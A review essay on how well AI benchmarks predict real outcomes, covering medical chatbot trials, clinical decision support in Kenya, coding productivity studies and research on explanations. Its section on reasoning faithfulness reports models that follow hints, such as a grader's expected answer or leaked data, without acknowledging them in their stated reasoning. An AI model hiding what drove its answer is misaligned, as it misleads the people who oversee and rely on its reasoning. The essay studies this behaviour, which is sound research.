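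The close agreement among capability tests also has more than one possible explanation. The 53 models range from ones small enough to run on a laptop to very large ones, and reasoning and knowledge may be distinct abilities that both improve as developers build larger models. Similarly, height correlates strongly with vocabulary among children aged 4 to 14 because both increase with age, even though height is not a measure of vocabulary. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the effect of general ability. Their results therefore provide little evidence about whether reasoning and knowledge tests would rank a few similarly capable models in the same order.

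When the researchers analysed models released before and after October 2024 separately, eight of the nine main results held in both groups, and the ninth pointed in the same direction with less certainty. The gap in agreement between capability and safety tests was larger among the newer models (0.38) than the older ones (0.21). However, 43 of the 53 models have open weights, and the sample includes none of the leading systems of late 2026.

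### The influence of test format

A model's rank on a test can depend partly on how well it handles the test's format. Psychologists check for this problem by measuring several qualities with several methods. If scores from two questionnaires on different qualities correlate more strongly than scores from a questionnaire and an interview on the same quality, the method is affecting the results.

Desai and colleagues found that a model's gender bias score depended heavily on which benchmark the evaluator chose. Gender and race scores from the same benchmark correlated much more closely than gender scores from different benchmarks, with an average difference in correlation of 0.72.

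They also examined tests of reasoning, reading comprehension and refusal, and estimated how strongly a shared format and a shared label each predicted agreement. The three formats were multiple choice, free text that a program compares with a fixed answer, and free text that another language model grades. Format was the better predictor, with a coefficient of 0.275, compared with 0.138 for label. When they grouped the formats into just two, tests graded by a language model and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the label no longer predicted greater agreement.

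The second result is hard to interpret because all but one of the refusal tests in this group used a language model as the grader, and none of the group's other tests did. Separating tests by grader was therefore almost the same as separating refusal from the other two qualities. The exception, a multiple-choice refusal test, grouped with the other multiple-choice tests instead of the other refusal tests. Choosing the safer of two options may require something different from declining a harmful request in conversation.

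A single benchmark can also measure something other than its stated subject. BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, includes questions such as who is strong, given only that Maria and John often go to the gym together. The correct answer is that there is not enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be relying on a stereotype, or it may just be bad at detecting missing information. The average correlation of BBQ accuracy with reasoning tests was 0.15 higher than its average correlation with other bias tests (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23).

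Developers rely on BBQ. Desai and colleagues report that its accuracy score was the only bias benchmark result in the release documents for OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. A high score shows that a model can avoid unsupported conclusions in short puzzles, but it gives a hospital little assurance that the model will take a woman's report of chest pain as seriously as a man's.

### The tested model and the product people use

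Evaluators usually send test questions through an API, an interface that lets software communicate directly with a model. Most people instead use a chat product, where the company may add hidden instructions, filters and other software. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) compared the two routes in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*. They used questions from nine benchmarks and sent the same prompts through both routes to seven systems from the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini families. Two of the study's senior researchers also worked on the study by Desai and colleagues, so the studies are not entirely independent.

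The researchers repeated every question five times between March and May 2026. They opened a new chat each time, turned off memory and, where possible, web search, and submitted the prompts through the API and the chat product within seconds of each other. All seven systems were more accurate through the API, by an average of 3.4 percentage points. Results were also more consistent through the API, where two attempts at the same question were both right or both wrong 96.9% of the time, compared with 94.8% in the chat product.

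Some gaps were much larger. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points lower in the chat product than through the API on a sycophancy test, which measures whether a model sides with the user in both of two opposite versions of a personal dispute. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 19 points lower on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. In some other cases the chat product scored higher, so a buyer cannot estimate its score by subtracting 3.4 points from the API score.

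Rankings also differed between the API and the chat product. On BBQ, GPT-5.4 Thinking beat GPT-5.3 Instant by 92.8% to 91.5% through the API but lost by 90.8% to 93.9% in the chat product. The average rank correlation between the two routes was 0.52 across the nine benchmarks. The correlation was 0.11 on MMLU, a broad knowledge test on which API scores ranged from about 92% to 96%, and 0.96 on a test where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%. Changing the route often erased or reversed small differences between systems but mostly preserved large ones.

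Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the chat products' behaviour through the API. Adding publicly circulated versions of the hidden instructions made the answers about as inconsistent as those in the chat products, but hardly changed the accuracy gap. They also adjusted the settings for randomness and reasoning, but these did not explain the gap.

The cause of the gap is uncertain because companies do not reveal exactly which version of a model runs in their chat products. The researchers matched versions by name and documentation, so part of the gap may come from comparing different models. This is a serious limitation for someone studying how hidden instructions affect a model. It matters less to a clinic whose staff will use the chat product, since the API score is a poor guide to that product whatever the reason. The clinic should test the version its staff will use. Even this study,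 however, used standard test questions rather than the longer conversations people have with chatbots.

### Which uses the items represent

Even a precise score from the right product covers only the tasks in the test. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a search tool built to make these tasks easier to inspect. A user describes a purpose in ordinary language, and the tool looks for relevant items among about 70,000 from more than 20 collections of benchmarks.

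The researchers searched for variations on 20 skills and had a language model judge whether the results were relevant. For writing a function in Python, 87% of the results were relevant, compared with 29% for Java and 10% for Go. A company that writes its software in Go would therefore learn little about its work from a high score for "coding". The difference was smaller for stories, from 76% for fantasy to 52% for historical fiction.

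Two sets of items on the same subject can also favour different models. Diddee and colleagues compared eight models and found that the best on a multiple-choice test of Hindu knowledge could rank nearly last on other items about Hinduism. The multiple-choice test covered facts, such as which gods are associated with a flying elephant, while the other items involved completing a passage. Someone building a study aid would need a different ranking from someone building a writing tool.

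The exact percentages may be inaccurate. Ten practitioners checked samples of the search results, and their ratings often differed from the language model's, with rank correlations between 0.15 and 0.50. But a simple keyword search showed the same general pattern, so the uneven coverage is probably real.

Other researchers have compared benchmarks with O*NET, a US government database of occupations and their tasks. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* covers 29 public benchmarks that test models as agents and are not yet saturated. Only 208 of 923 occupations had a task with at least five test prompts. These included 29 of the 36 computing and mathematics occupations, but only 12 of the 89 healthcare practitioner occupations.

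Mercor supplies human experts to AI developers and produces its own benchmarks, so it benefits commercially if developers conclude from these gaps that they need more tests. Its map also leaves out older question-and-answer benchmarks, which makes coverage look lower.

In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) used a language model to match tasks from 43 agent benchmarks to occupations. Most of the testing concerned computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. They estimated that 88% of management work is digital, but only 1.4% of the test examples covered management. For legal work, the figures were 70% and 0.3%. They suggest that developers favour tasks that are easy to specify and check.

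Counting the work activities that have a benchmark can overstate how well benchmarks cover them. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) matches 452 public benchmarks to O*NET's 41 general work activities and finds at least one benchmark for 24 of them. "Assisting and Caring for Others" has 21 benchmarks, but nine are versions of MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test. Caring for a frightened patient requires medical knowledge, but a knowledge test does not measure how a nurse speaks to the patient or notices that something is wrong.

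Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three benchmarks based on paid digital work. They expect progress on these tests to go along with real usefulness, but note that the tasks are well defined and largely self-contained. Even high scores on these realistic tasks would therefore not mean that AI could do whole jobs, in which people often have to work out what the task is.

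### When models have seen the test

Contamination occurs when a model's training data include test items or close copies of them, so the model can recall an answer instead of working it out. Bean and colleagues note that this can happen even when developers act in good faith, because training data come from large parts of the internet. Developers can also overfit to a test without seeing its items, by repeatedly keeping the techniques that raise its score.

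Researchers can check whether a model has trained on a benchmark's questions by testing it on new questions of the same kind. Models did significantly worse on new questions resembling those in GSM8K, which Bean and colleagues consider a likely sign of contamination. They advise benchmark makers to keep some items secret and to include a distinctive string of text that can be used to detect whether a model has trained on the file.

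Mercor more recently extended GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations. Claude Opus 5 scored 85.6% on the public version and 62.9% on the extended one, while Claude Fable 5 scored 78.6% and 65.3%. Contamination could explain these drops, but the new tasks may also be harder. Harder tasks alone would not obviously explain why the two models changed places, although a different mix of tasks could. Mercor has a commercial interest in these results too. To isolate the effect of contamination, researchers would need new tasks that people find exactly as difficult as the old ones.

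### Agreement between tests and real outcomes

Statistical studies can show that a score is unstable, has a misleading label or covers the wrong tasks. They can also support a test, for example by showing that refusal and over-refusal are distinct. But these studies compare scores with other scores, so even very close agreement between two tests does not show that either one predicts what happens to users.

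Suppose two tests of medical advice have a correlation of 0.9 with each other, and both have the same correlation *r* with patients' recovery. For any three quantities, the correlations must fit together mathematically. In this case the condition is

1 + 2(0.9)*r*² − 0.9² − 2*r*² ≥ 0,

which gives *r*² ≤ 0.95. So *r* can be anything from about −0.97 to 0.97. Patients of the higher-scoring systems might recover much more often, no more often, or less often. The tests could agree simply because both use exam questions, while recovery depends on whether patients describe their symptoms fully and follow the advice.

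Tests that correlate weakly with each other can still be useful. If two tests are uncorrelated but each has a correlation of 0.6 with patients' recovery, together they account for 72% of the variation in recovery (0.6² + 0.6²). One might measure medical accuracy and the other clear explanation. A buyer who discarded one because it was uncorrelated with the other could account for only 36%.

None of the 56 benchmarks in the study by Desai and colleagues recorded whether a person made a better decision or came to harm. To find that out, researchers have to observe people using the systems and measure what they achieve. More models or more tests of the same kind would not provide that information.

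## Experiments that compare scores with what users achieve

An AI system's effect on a clinic's patients is the difference between how they fare with it and how they would have fared without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes for one patient, so researchers compare groups of people.

Comparing people who use a system with people who don't can mislead. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* covers 116,890 sessions on a public symptom-checking website, where visitors could choose between a questionnaire and a conversation with a language model. If the people who chose the conversation were more inclined to go to hospital afterwards, the model might have alarmed them, or sicker people might have been more likely to choose the conversation.

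Random assignment takes this choice away from users. Researchers want to know the average difference between a person's outcome with the system and the same person's outcome without it. If people are randomly assigned to have the system or not, the two groups start out alike except for random differences, which shrink as the groups grow. The difference between the groups' average outcomes then estimates the effect of having the system, including the effect of what people do with it, such as leaving out a symptom or ignoring the advice.

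### A trial with members of the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether language models help people decide what to do about a health problem. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. The doctors revised each scenario until they agreed on the right course of action, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions a patient should consider.

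The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to four groups. Three groups used a language model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. For each of up to two scenarios, participants chose a course of action and named the conditions behind their choice. An answer about conditions was correct if it included at least one from the doctors' list.

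When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%.

The control group named a relevant condition more often than the model users did, with odds of success 1.76 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). For example, if one in three model users succeeded, about 47% of the control group would have. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right course of action, which was 43% overall, compared with 20% for random guessing. Every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

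The control group had internet access, so these results do not show that a model is worse than no help at all. The comparison is still realistic, because most people deciding whether to ask a chatbot about a symptom also have internet access.

### Where the right answers were lost

The researchers also searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which shows how much information was lost before users gave their final answers.

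| Stage | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User's final answer includes one | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Average number of relevant conditions in the final answer (95% confidence interval) | 0.42–0.54 | 0.39–0.50 | 0.34–0.43 |

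The control group's final answers contained an average of 0.55 to 0.67 relevant conditions.

Command R+ scored lowest when tested alone and highest in conversation, but its users named the fewest relevant conditions. Some of these differences could be due to chance, but they give a buyer little reason to expect the model that scores best alone to work best for users. The ranking also depended on the task. When tested alone, Llama 3 was the best of the three at naming conditions but the worst at choosing a course of action, with 48.8% correct compared with 64.7% for GPT-4o and 55.5% for Command R+.

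Part of the first loss came from users' incomplete descriptions. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the user added symptoms later. Doctors ask questions partly because patients don't know which symptoms matter, and a medical chatbot would need to ask questions too.

The models also made mistakes. When two users described the symptoms of a brain bleed in very similar words, a model correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, the model recommended both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number to a user in the UK.

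Users then left many of the correct suggestions out of their final answers. Models mentioned a relevant condition in at least 65.7% of conversations, but fewer than 34.5% of final answers included one, so users kept a correct suggestion at most about half the time (34.5/65.7 ≈ 0.53). The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions users listed in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, so users chose among the suggestions only slightly better than chance.

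This limits what a more knowledgeable model could achieve by itself. If a model mentioned a relevant condition in every conversation but users still kept only half of the correct suggestions, about half of the final answers would include a relevant condition, which is close to what the control group probably achieved without a model.

*Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) divides the 61-point fall from about 95% to 34% into three parts. It attributes 12 points to how patients word their questions, 19 to the back-and-forth of conversation and 30 to what people do with the answer. The figures in the table suggest a slightly different split, with an average of 26 points lost before the user's final decision and about 34 after it. On either estimate, a test of the model's answers could not detect roughly half of the loss.

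### Exam questions and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. They took 236 questions about the relevant conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models usually scored at least 60%, the approximate pass mark. For each combination of model and scenario, the researchers compared the model's exam score with the accuracy of the people using it. The exam score was higher than users' accuracy in identifying conditions in all 30 comparisons, and higher than their accuracy in choosing a course of action in 26 of 30. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users gave the right answer.

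The two sets of results were also largely uncorrelated, so the exam scores could not have been used to predict which scenarios would cause trouble. Only six exam questions concerned tinnitus and ten concerned brain bleeds, so some of the scores are imprecise, which weakens correlations. Establishing whether models with higher exam scores generally help people more would take a similar trial with many more models, since this one had only three.

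The researchers also tested simulated users, which seem a promising compromise because a developer can run thousands of conversations without recruiting anyone. They had GPT-4o play the patient in each scenario, told it that it had no medical knowledge, and let it consult each of the three models ten times per scenario. The simulated patients did much better than the real participants, naming a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and choosing the right course of action in 57.3%.

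The simulated patients also behaved too consistently. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right course of action or none did. The researchers fitted a line relating simulated accuracy to real accuracy across the scenarios. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated patients did 10 percentage points better on a scenario, real people also did 10 points better. The slopes for the course of action were 0.33, 0.31 and 0.20, and those for naming conditions were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01.

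A developer relying on this simulation would therefore have been too optimistic and would have learned little about where real users struggle. The result applies only to one simulated patient with one set of instructions. A better simulation might imitate people's omissions and misreadings, but its makers would need data from real users to check.

### Would newer models help people more?

The participants used models from 2024, which have since been replaced by much stronger ones. Newer models might reduce both losses by asking better questions and explaining more clearly which suggestion matters most. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether people using them would also do better. Only a trial with those models can show whether they would. The participants also used the models through the researchers' own chat page, so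 a commercial chatbot might have given somewhat different results even in 2024.

Another objection is that the trial's participants were not ill. Someone paid £2.25 to imagine a headache may put less effort into the conversation than someone who has one, although real fear could make it harder to describe symptoms or follow advice. But the control group had the same scenarios and pay, so low effort alone does not explain why its members named more relevant conditions. Participants also had little chance to learn from experience, since they handled at most two scenarios in one sitting.

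Most of the conditions were common, which may have favoured search engines. A model can greatly help people who have some medical training and are diagnosing harder cases. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 68 medical students to diagnose written cases with or without a language model. Students with a model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. For granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of students with a model got the diagnosis right and none of the others did.

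Expertise does not guarantee that a user will benefit from AI, though medical students may know which findings to report and which suggestions to dismiss. Bean and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI assistance did not make radiologists better at reading chest X-rays, even though the AI alone outperformed them. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) found that what clinicians tell a model can make its recommendations better or worse, so a doctor with a wrong hunch could get a worse answer than the model would have given alone.

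### AI support in Kenyan clinics

Two studies from Kenya allow a comparison between performance on written cases and what happened to patients. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026) gave five models and a group of Kenyan doctors 507 cases written by local nurses. Six experienced family physicians rated the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing their source. The models received higher average ratings than the doctors on 9 of 11 criteria. For agreement with medical guidelines, the models averaged between 4.25 and 4.72, while the doctors averaged 2.86.

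The doctors wrote their answers by hand in a workshop, and most participants had less than a year's experience. Even so, a health ministry might see this result as a strong case for putting a model in every clinic.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in 16 Penda Health clinics in and around Nairobi. Penda is a private network where most patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, a tool that uses GPT-4o to check their notes during a visit and warn them of possible errors. They assigned clinicians rather than patients because a clinician who used the tool for one patient might apply what they learned from it to the next.

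The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. These raw rates can be misleading because the split between the two groups differed by clinic. One clinic had 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without, while another had 90 and 585. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers estimate an effect of between 13 fewer failures and 1 more per 1,000 patients, so a small benefit is quite possible but a large one is unlikely.

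The tool did improve the clinicians' written records. Experts reviewed 2,000 visits and found that clinicians with the tool had 1.74 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and 1.71 times the odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan. A buyer who measured only the quality of the notes would have considered the tool a clear success.

Clinicians often did not fully follow the tool's advice. The experts examined 1,000 of its most serious warnings and rated 92% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed 19.5%, partly followed 57.3% and ignored the rest. The experts considered the clinician's decision justified in only 28.4% of these cases. Researchers have tried to improve such decisions with explanations, but clinicians under pressure may not have time to read them.

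Other factors could also explain why better notes did not produce clearly better outcomes. Most patients recover from a minor infection whether or not their treatment plan is ideal, and some cannot afford the medicine or stop taking it. Penda already audited its clinicians' work, so the tool may have had fewer errors to correct than it would elsewhere. Clinicians in the two groups also worked side by side and could share what they had learned, which would have made the groups' results more alike.

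An earlier study of a nearly identical tool at Penda had more favourable results. Shroff (2025), in *Kenya’s AI Consult reduces errors in 20000 clinical encounters*, reported 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) discloses that several of the researchers worked with Penda. The two studies are compatible because the earlier one measured errors in patients' records and the later one measured whether treatment failed.

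Individual patients may still have benefited a great deal. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who said the tool helped her catch an infant's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed. Researchers still need the comparison across thousands of visits, because one account cannot establish how often the tool helps or how often a poor warning misleads a clinician.

The trial also found that the model cost about $0.04 per patient, while spending on antibiotics fell by about $0.15. Patients were equally satisfied in both groups, and a typical visit took 11 minutes with or without the tool. A clinic network could reasonably adopt the tool for better records and lower spending, but it should not promise patients that they will recover more often.

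### Programmers who felt faster

Coding is among the tasks that benchmarks cover best, yet AI tools slowed experienced developers in a trial that the research organisation METR ran in early 2025. The 16 developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. They took 19% longer when they could. They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

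The 19% figure comes from a small group of experts using early-2025 tools and is a poor guide to what today's far more capable models do. In a February 2026 update, METR reported signs that AI was now speeding developers up, but considered its new estimates unreliable. Some developers had become unwilling to work without AI, or withheld tasks they did not want to do without it, so the tasks left in the trial probably understated the benefit.

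The gap between the developers' impressions and their measured times still matters to buyers, who may make the same mistake if they end a pilot project with a satisfaction survey. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* finds that research on chatbots for judging one's own symptoms also relies largely on what people say they intend to do rather than what they do.

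### AI compared with doctors

Some of the most impressive medical results come from studies in which AI competes with doctors instead of assisting them. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study of its diagnostic system MAI-DxO in *Science*, under the heading *Building Medical Superintelligence*. The system coordinates several AI agents that question a simulated patient, order tests and debate possible diagnoses.

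EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for doctors who could consult textbooks and online references. On more typical cases from emergency departments, the figures were 80% and 47%. The second result is especially relevant to ordinary hospitals because it shows that the system's advantage extends beyond rare conditions.

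The size of the gap depends on the conditions set for the doctors, and letting them look things up narrowed it considerably even though the AI stayed the same. Without references, doctors scored 22% on the complex cases. In an earlier version of the test, described in The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, 21 generalists who could not use search engines, textbooks or colleagues scored 19.9%, and the AI scored 85%. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) points out that specialists or teams usually handle such complex cases, and the study did not include them.

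This is strong evidence that the system can diagnose a simulated case better than a generalist working alone. A hospital that wants to give the system to its doctors still needs to know how well they diagnose with it. The chest X-ray experiment and the Kenyan trial suggest that doctors may reject much of its good advice. If a hospital wants patients to use the system directly, it faces the problem that Bean and colleagues found, because real patients forget symptoms and misunderstand questions in ways that a simulated case may not.

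The complex cases also all came from a journal that selects instructive illnesses. Suppose, hypothetically, that a system correctly identifies a rare disease in 83 of 100 patients who have one, but wrongly suspects one in 5% of other patients. In a clinic where 1 patient in 1,000 has such a disease, it would raise about 60 false alarms for every correct diagnosis. MAI-DxO may do much better, but the 83% score is not enough to rule this problem out.

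A correct diagnosis helps patients only if it leads to better treatment. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which real patients will use the system and researchers will compare its assessments with doctors'. This would show whether the diagnoses remain accurate when patients describe their own symptoms. To find out whether the system helps more patients recover, researchers would have to randomly assign some patients to care that uses it.

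### Cost, speed and duration

Trials become expensive when the outcome is rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in treatment failures from *p*₁ to *p*₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

patients. For a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, about the size of the average effect estimated in Kenya, this gives nearly 10,800 patients per group. That is more than twice as many as the Kenyan trial had, and assigning clinicians instead of patients raises the number further. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest change in deaths or hospital admissions would take over 100,000 patients.

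Trials with invented scenarios are much cheaper. The 1,298 participants in the British trial received £2.25 each, about £2,900 in total, although the doctors' and researchers' time would add considerably to the cost. A company about to offer medical advice to millions of people can easily afford such a test. Raman and colleagues suggest that evaluators first use real conversations to check whether a benchmark's questions resemble those people ask, and run trials only once the model answers real questions adequately.

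Models also change faster than researchers can publish. Bean and colleagues finished collecting data in October 2024, and their article appeared 16 months later. The Kenyan trial enrolled its last patient in July 2025, and its results were published about a year later. Agweyu and colleagues describe their result as a "temporal benchmark" rather than a fixed estimate of what AI can do. A buyer can still learn from an old trial what went wrong, such as users leaving out symptoms or clinicians dismissing good warnings, and check whether the new version has the same problems.

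Most trials are also short. Fourteen days is long enough to see whether an infection clears up, but not whether better records prevent a stroke five years later or whether clinicians who rely on a tool gradually lose skills. A result from private clinics in Nairobi also may not apply to a rural public hospital, where staff have less support and the tool could help more.

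## Experiments on explanations

Better explanations might have helped the clinicians in the Kenyan trial accept more of the AI tool's good advice while still catching its bad advice.

An explanation can succeed or fail in three separate ways. It is faithful if it reflects what the system computed, understandable if people can grasp it, and useful if it helps them make better decisions. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan mainly because of the applicant's postcode. A letter that gives low income as the reason is easy to understand but unfaithful. A printout of the model's calculations is faithful, but nobody could follow it. A letter that gives the postcode as the reason is faithful and understandable, but a loan officer who reads it may still approve and refuse the wrong people.

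### Three levels of testing

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish three levels at which researchers can test explanations.

| Level | What researchers do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionally grounded | Calculate a proxy for quality, without participants | Count a model's rules, assuming that fewer rules are easier to follow |
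| Human-grounded | Give people a simplified task | Ask members of the public to predict a model's output from its explanation |
| Application-grounded | Observe real users doing the real task | Compare doctors' diagnoses with and without explanations |

Doshi-Velez and Kim consider proxies most appropriate once experiments with people have validated them. For real tasks, they recommend also measuring how much an explanation from another person helps, as a baseline for the machine's explanation.

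Few papers on explainable AI test explanations with people. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a large database. Only 253 had a title or abstract with phrases such as "user evaluation", and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, had tested an explanation method with people. The search would miss papers that described their participants in other words, so the true share is probably higher. An earlier review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, which Suh and colleagues cite, found that one in five involved users.

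Even these counts are weak evidence about real tasks. Many of the 128 studies recruited college students, and some only asked participants whether they found the method explainable. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of research on language technology, reports that application-grounded tests are rare because they take a long time and each one applies to a single use.

### An automatic measure of fidelity

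If an explanation gives a model's real reasons, it should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turn this idea into a measure that needs no participants:

1. A model reads a case, such as a patient's profile, gives an answer (heart disease or not) and explains it.
2. The researchers pick a second patient from the same dataset whose profile differs in at most two features.
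3. Another model, the predictor, guesses how the first model will answer for the second patient, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model answers for the second patient, and the researchers check both guesses.

If *A*₀ is the predictor's accuracy without explanations and *A*₁ its accuracy with them, the normalised simulatability gain is

NSG = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀).

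For example, if explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, they remove 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, and the gain is 0.3. A gain of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative gain means the explanations lower accuracy.

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the gains ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. A model's own explanations helped more than those other models wrote for the same answers, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that models have some access to their own reasons. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong guess. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men.

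This measure does not assess whether the reasons are good. A model that refused every applicant from one district would get a perfect score if its explanations stated that rule. The predictors are also language models, which may use an explanation better than people do.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a similar test with 28 volunteers, who predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, a difference that could be due to chance, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Some of that increase in confidence may have come from practice, since the volunteers always saw the version without explanations first. When language models made the predictions, explanations improved their accuracy by about 15 or 30 points on average, depending on the model. These gains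 are not strictly comparable with the volunteers', because the language models could apparently decline to guess. Still, a developer who relied on the automatic result would have greatly overestimated how much the explanations helped the volunteers.

### Does written reasoning reflect what drove the answer?

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers can test whether this reasoning is faithful by asking a question twice, once as it stands and once with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint. In 2025, Chen and co-authors found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

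*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the experiment to 12 open-weight models and 498 multiple-choice questions. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 69.7% of them. This rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, with little relation to model size, and also varied with the kind of hint.

| Hint in the question | Answers it changed | Hint acknowledged |
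|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Hidden data label this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The low rate for the professor's opinion matters in a clinic because a doctor who mentions a wrong hunch may influence a model in a similar way. The model's reasoning might then present the hunch as the model's own conclusion.

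These percentages depend heavily on how the reasoning is graded. The main grader, a language model, judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A second method first searched for telltale phrases, so a passing mention was enough, and it gave an overall rate of 82.6%. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models by the second method (98.9%) and seventh by the main one (68.3%). Young's hints were also more explicit than those of Chen and co-authors, which could partly explain why DeepSeek-R1 now acknowledged 74.8% of them.

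Users who read only the final answer learn much less. In a rough keyword search, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

A model can also state a reason that does not affect its answer. Researchers can test whether a written step matters by editing the text and checking whether the answer changes. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) compared this method with a stricter one, which alters the model's internal state so that a particular new answer should follow if the step matters. Editing the text gave a faithfulness rate of 88.2%, 11.4 points higher than the stricter test gave. A smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, scored 54.8% on the stricter test, and its rate fell from 68% on two-step problems to 30% on six-step ones. *From Concept Alignment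 to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise concludes that a resemblance between the written reasoning and a model's internal concepts is not enough evidence, and that researchers have to remove those concepts and check whether the answer becomes less likely.

Incomplete reasoning can still be useful to someone who reads many examples of it. If a model's stated reasoning mentions professors' opinions in half of the cases where the model followed them, an auditor with a thousand transcripts will probably discover the pattern. An applicant with one refusal letter cannot tell whether its explanation leaves out something that influenced the decision.

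### Do explanations improve decisions?

*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) randomly assigned 300 people to decide without AI, with an AI prediction, or with a prediction and a simple rule that explained it. Half judged whether people had high incomes, and half judged whether defendants would reoffend. Predictions improved accuracy on the income task, but adding explanations made no significant further difference. On the reoffending task, neither kind of help significantly changed accuracy. Participants followed the AI about equally often with and without explanations.

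Without the group that saw predictions alone, the researchers would have compared explained predictions only with no AI, and could have credited the explanations with an improvement that came from the predictions.

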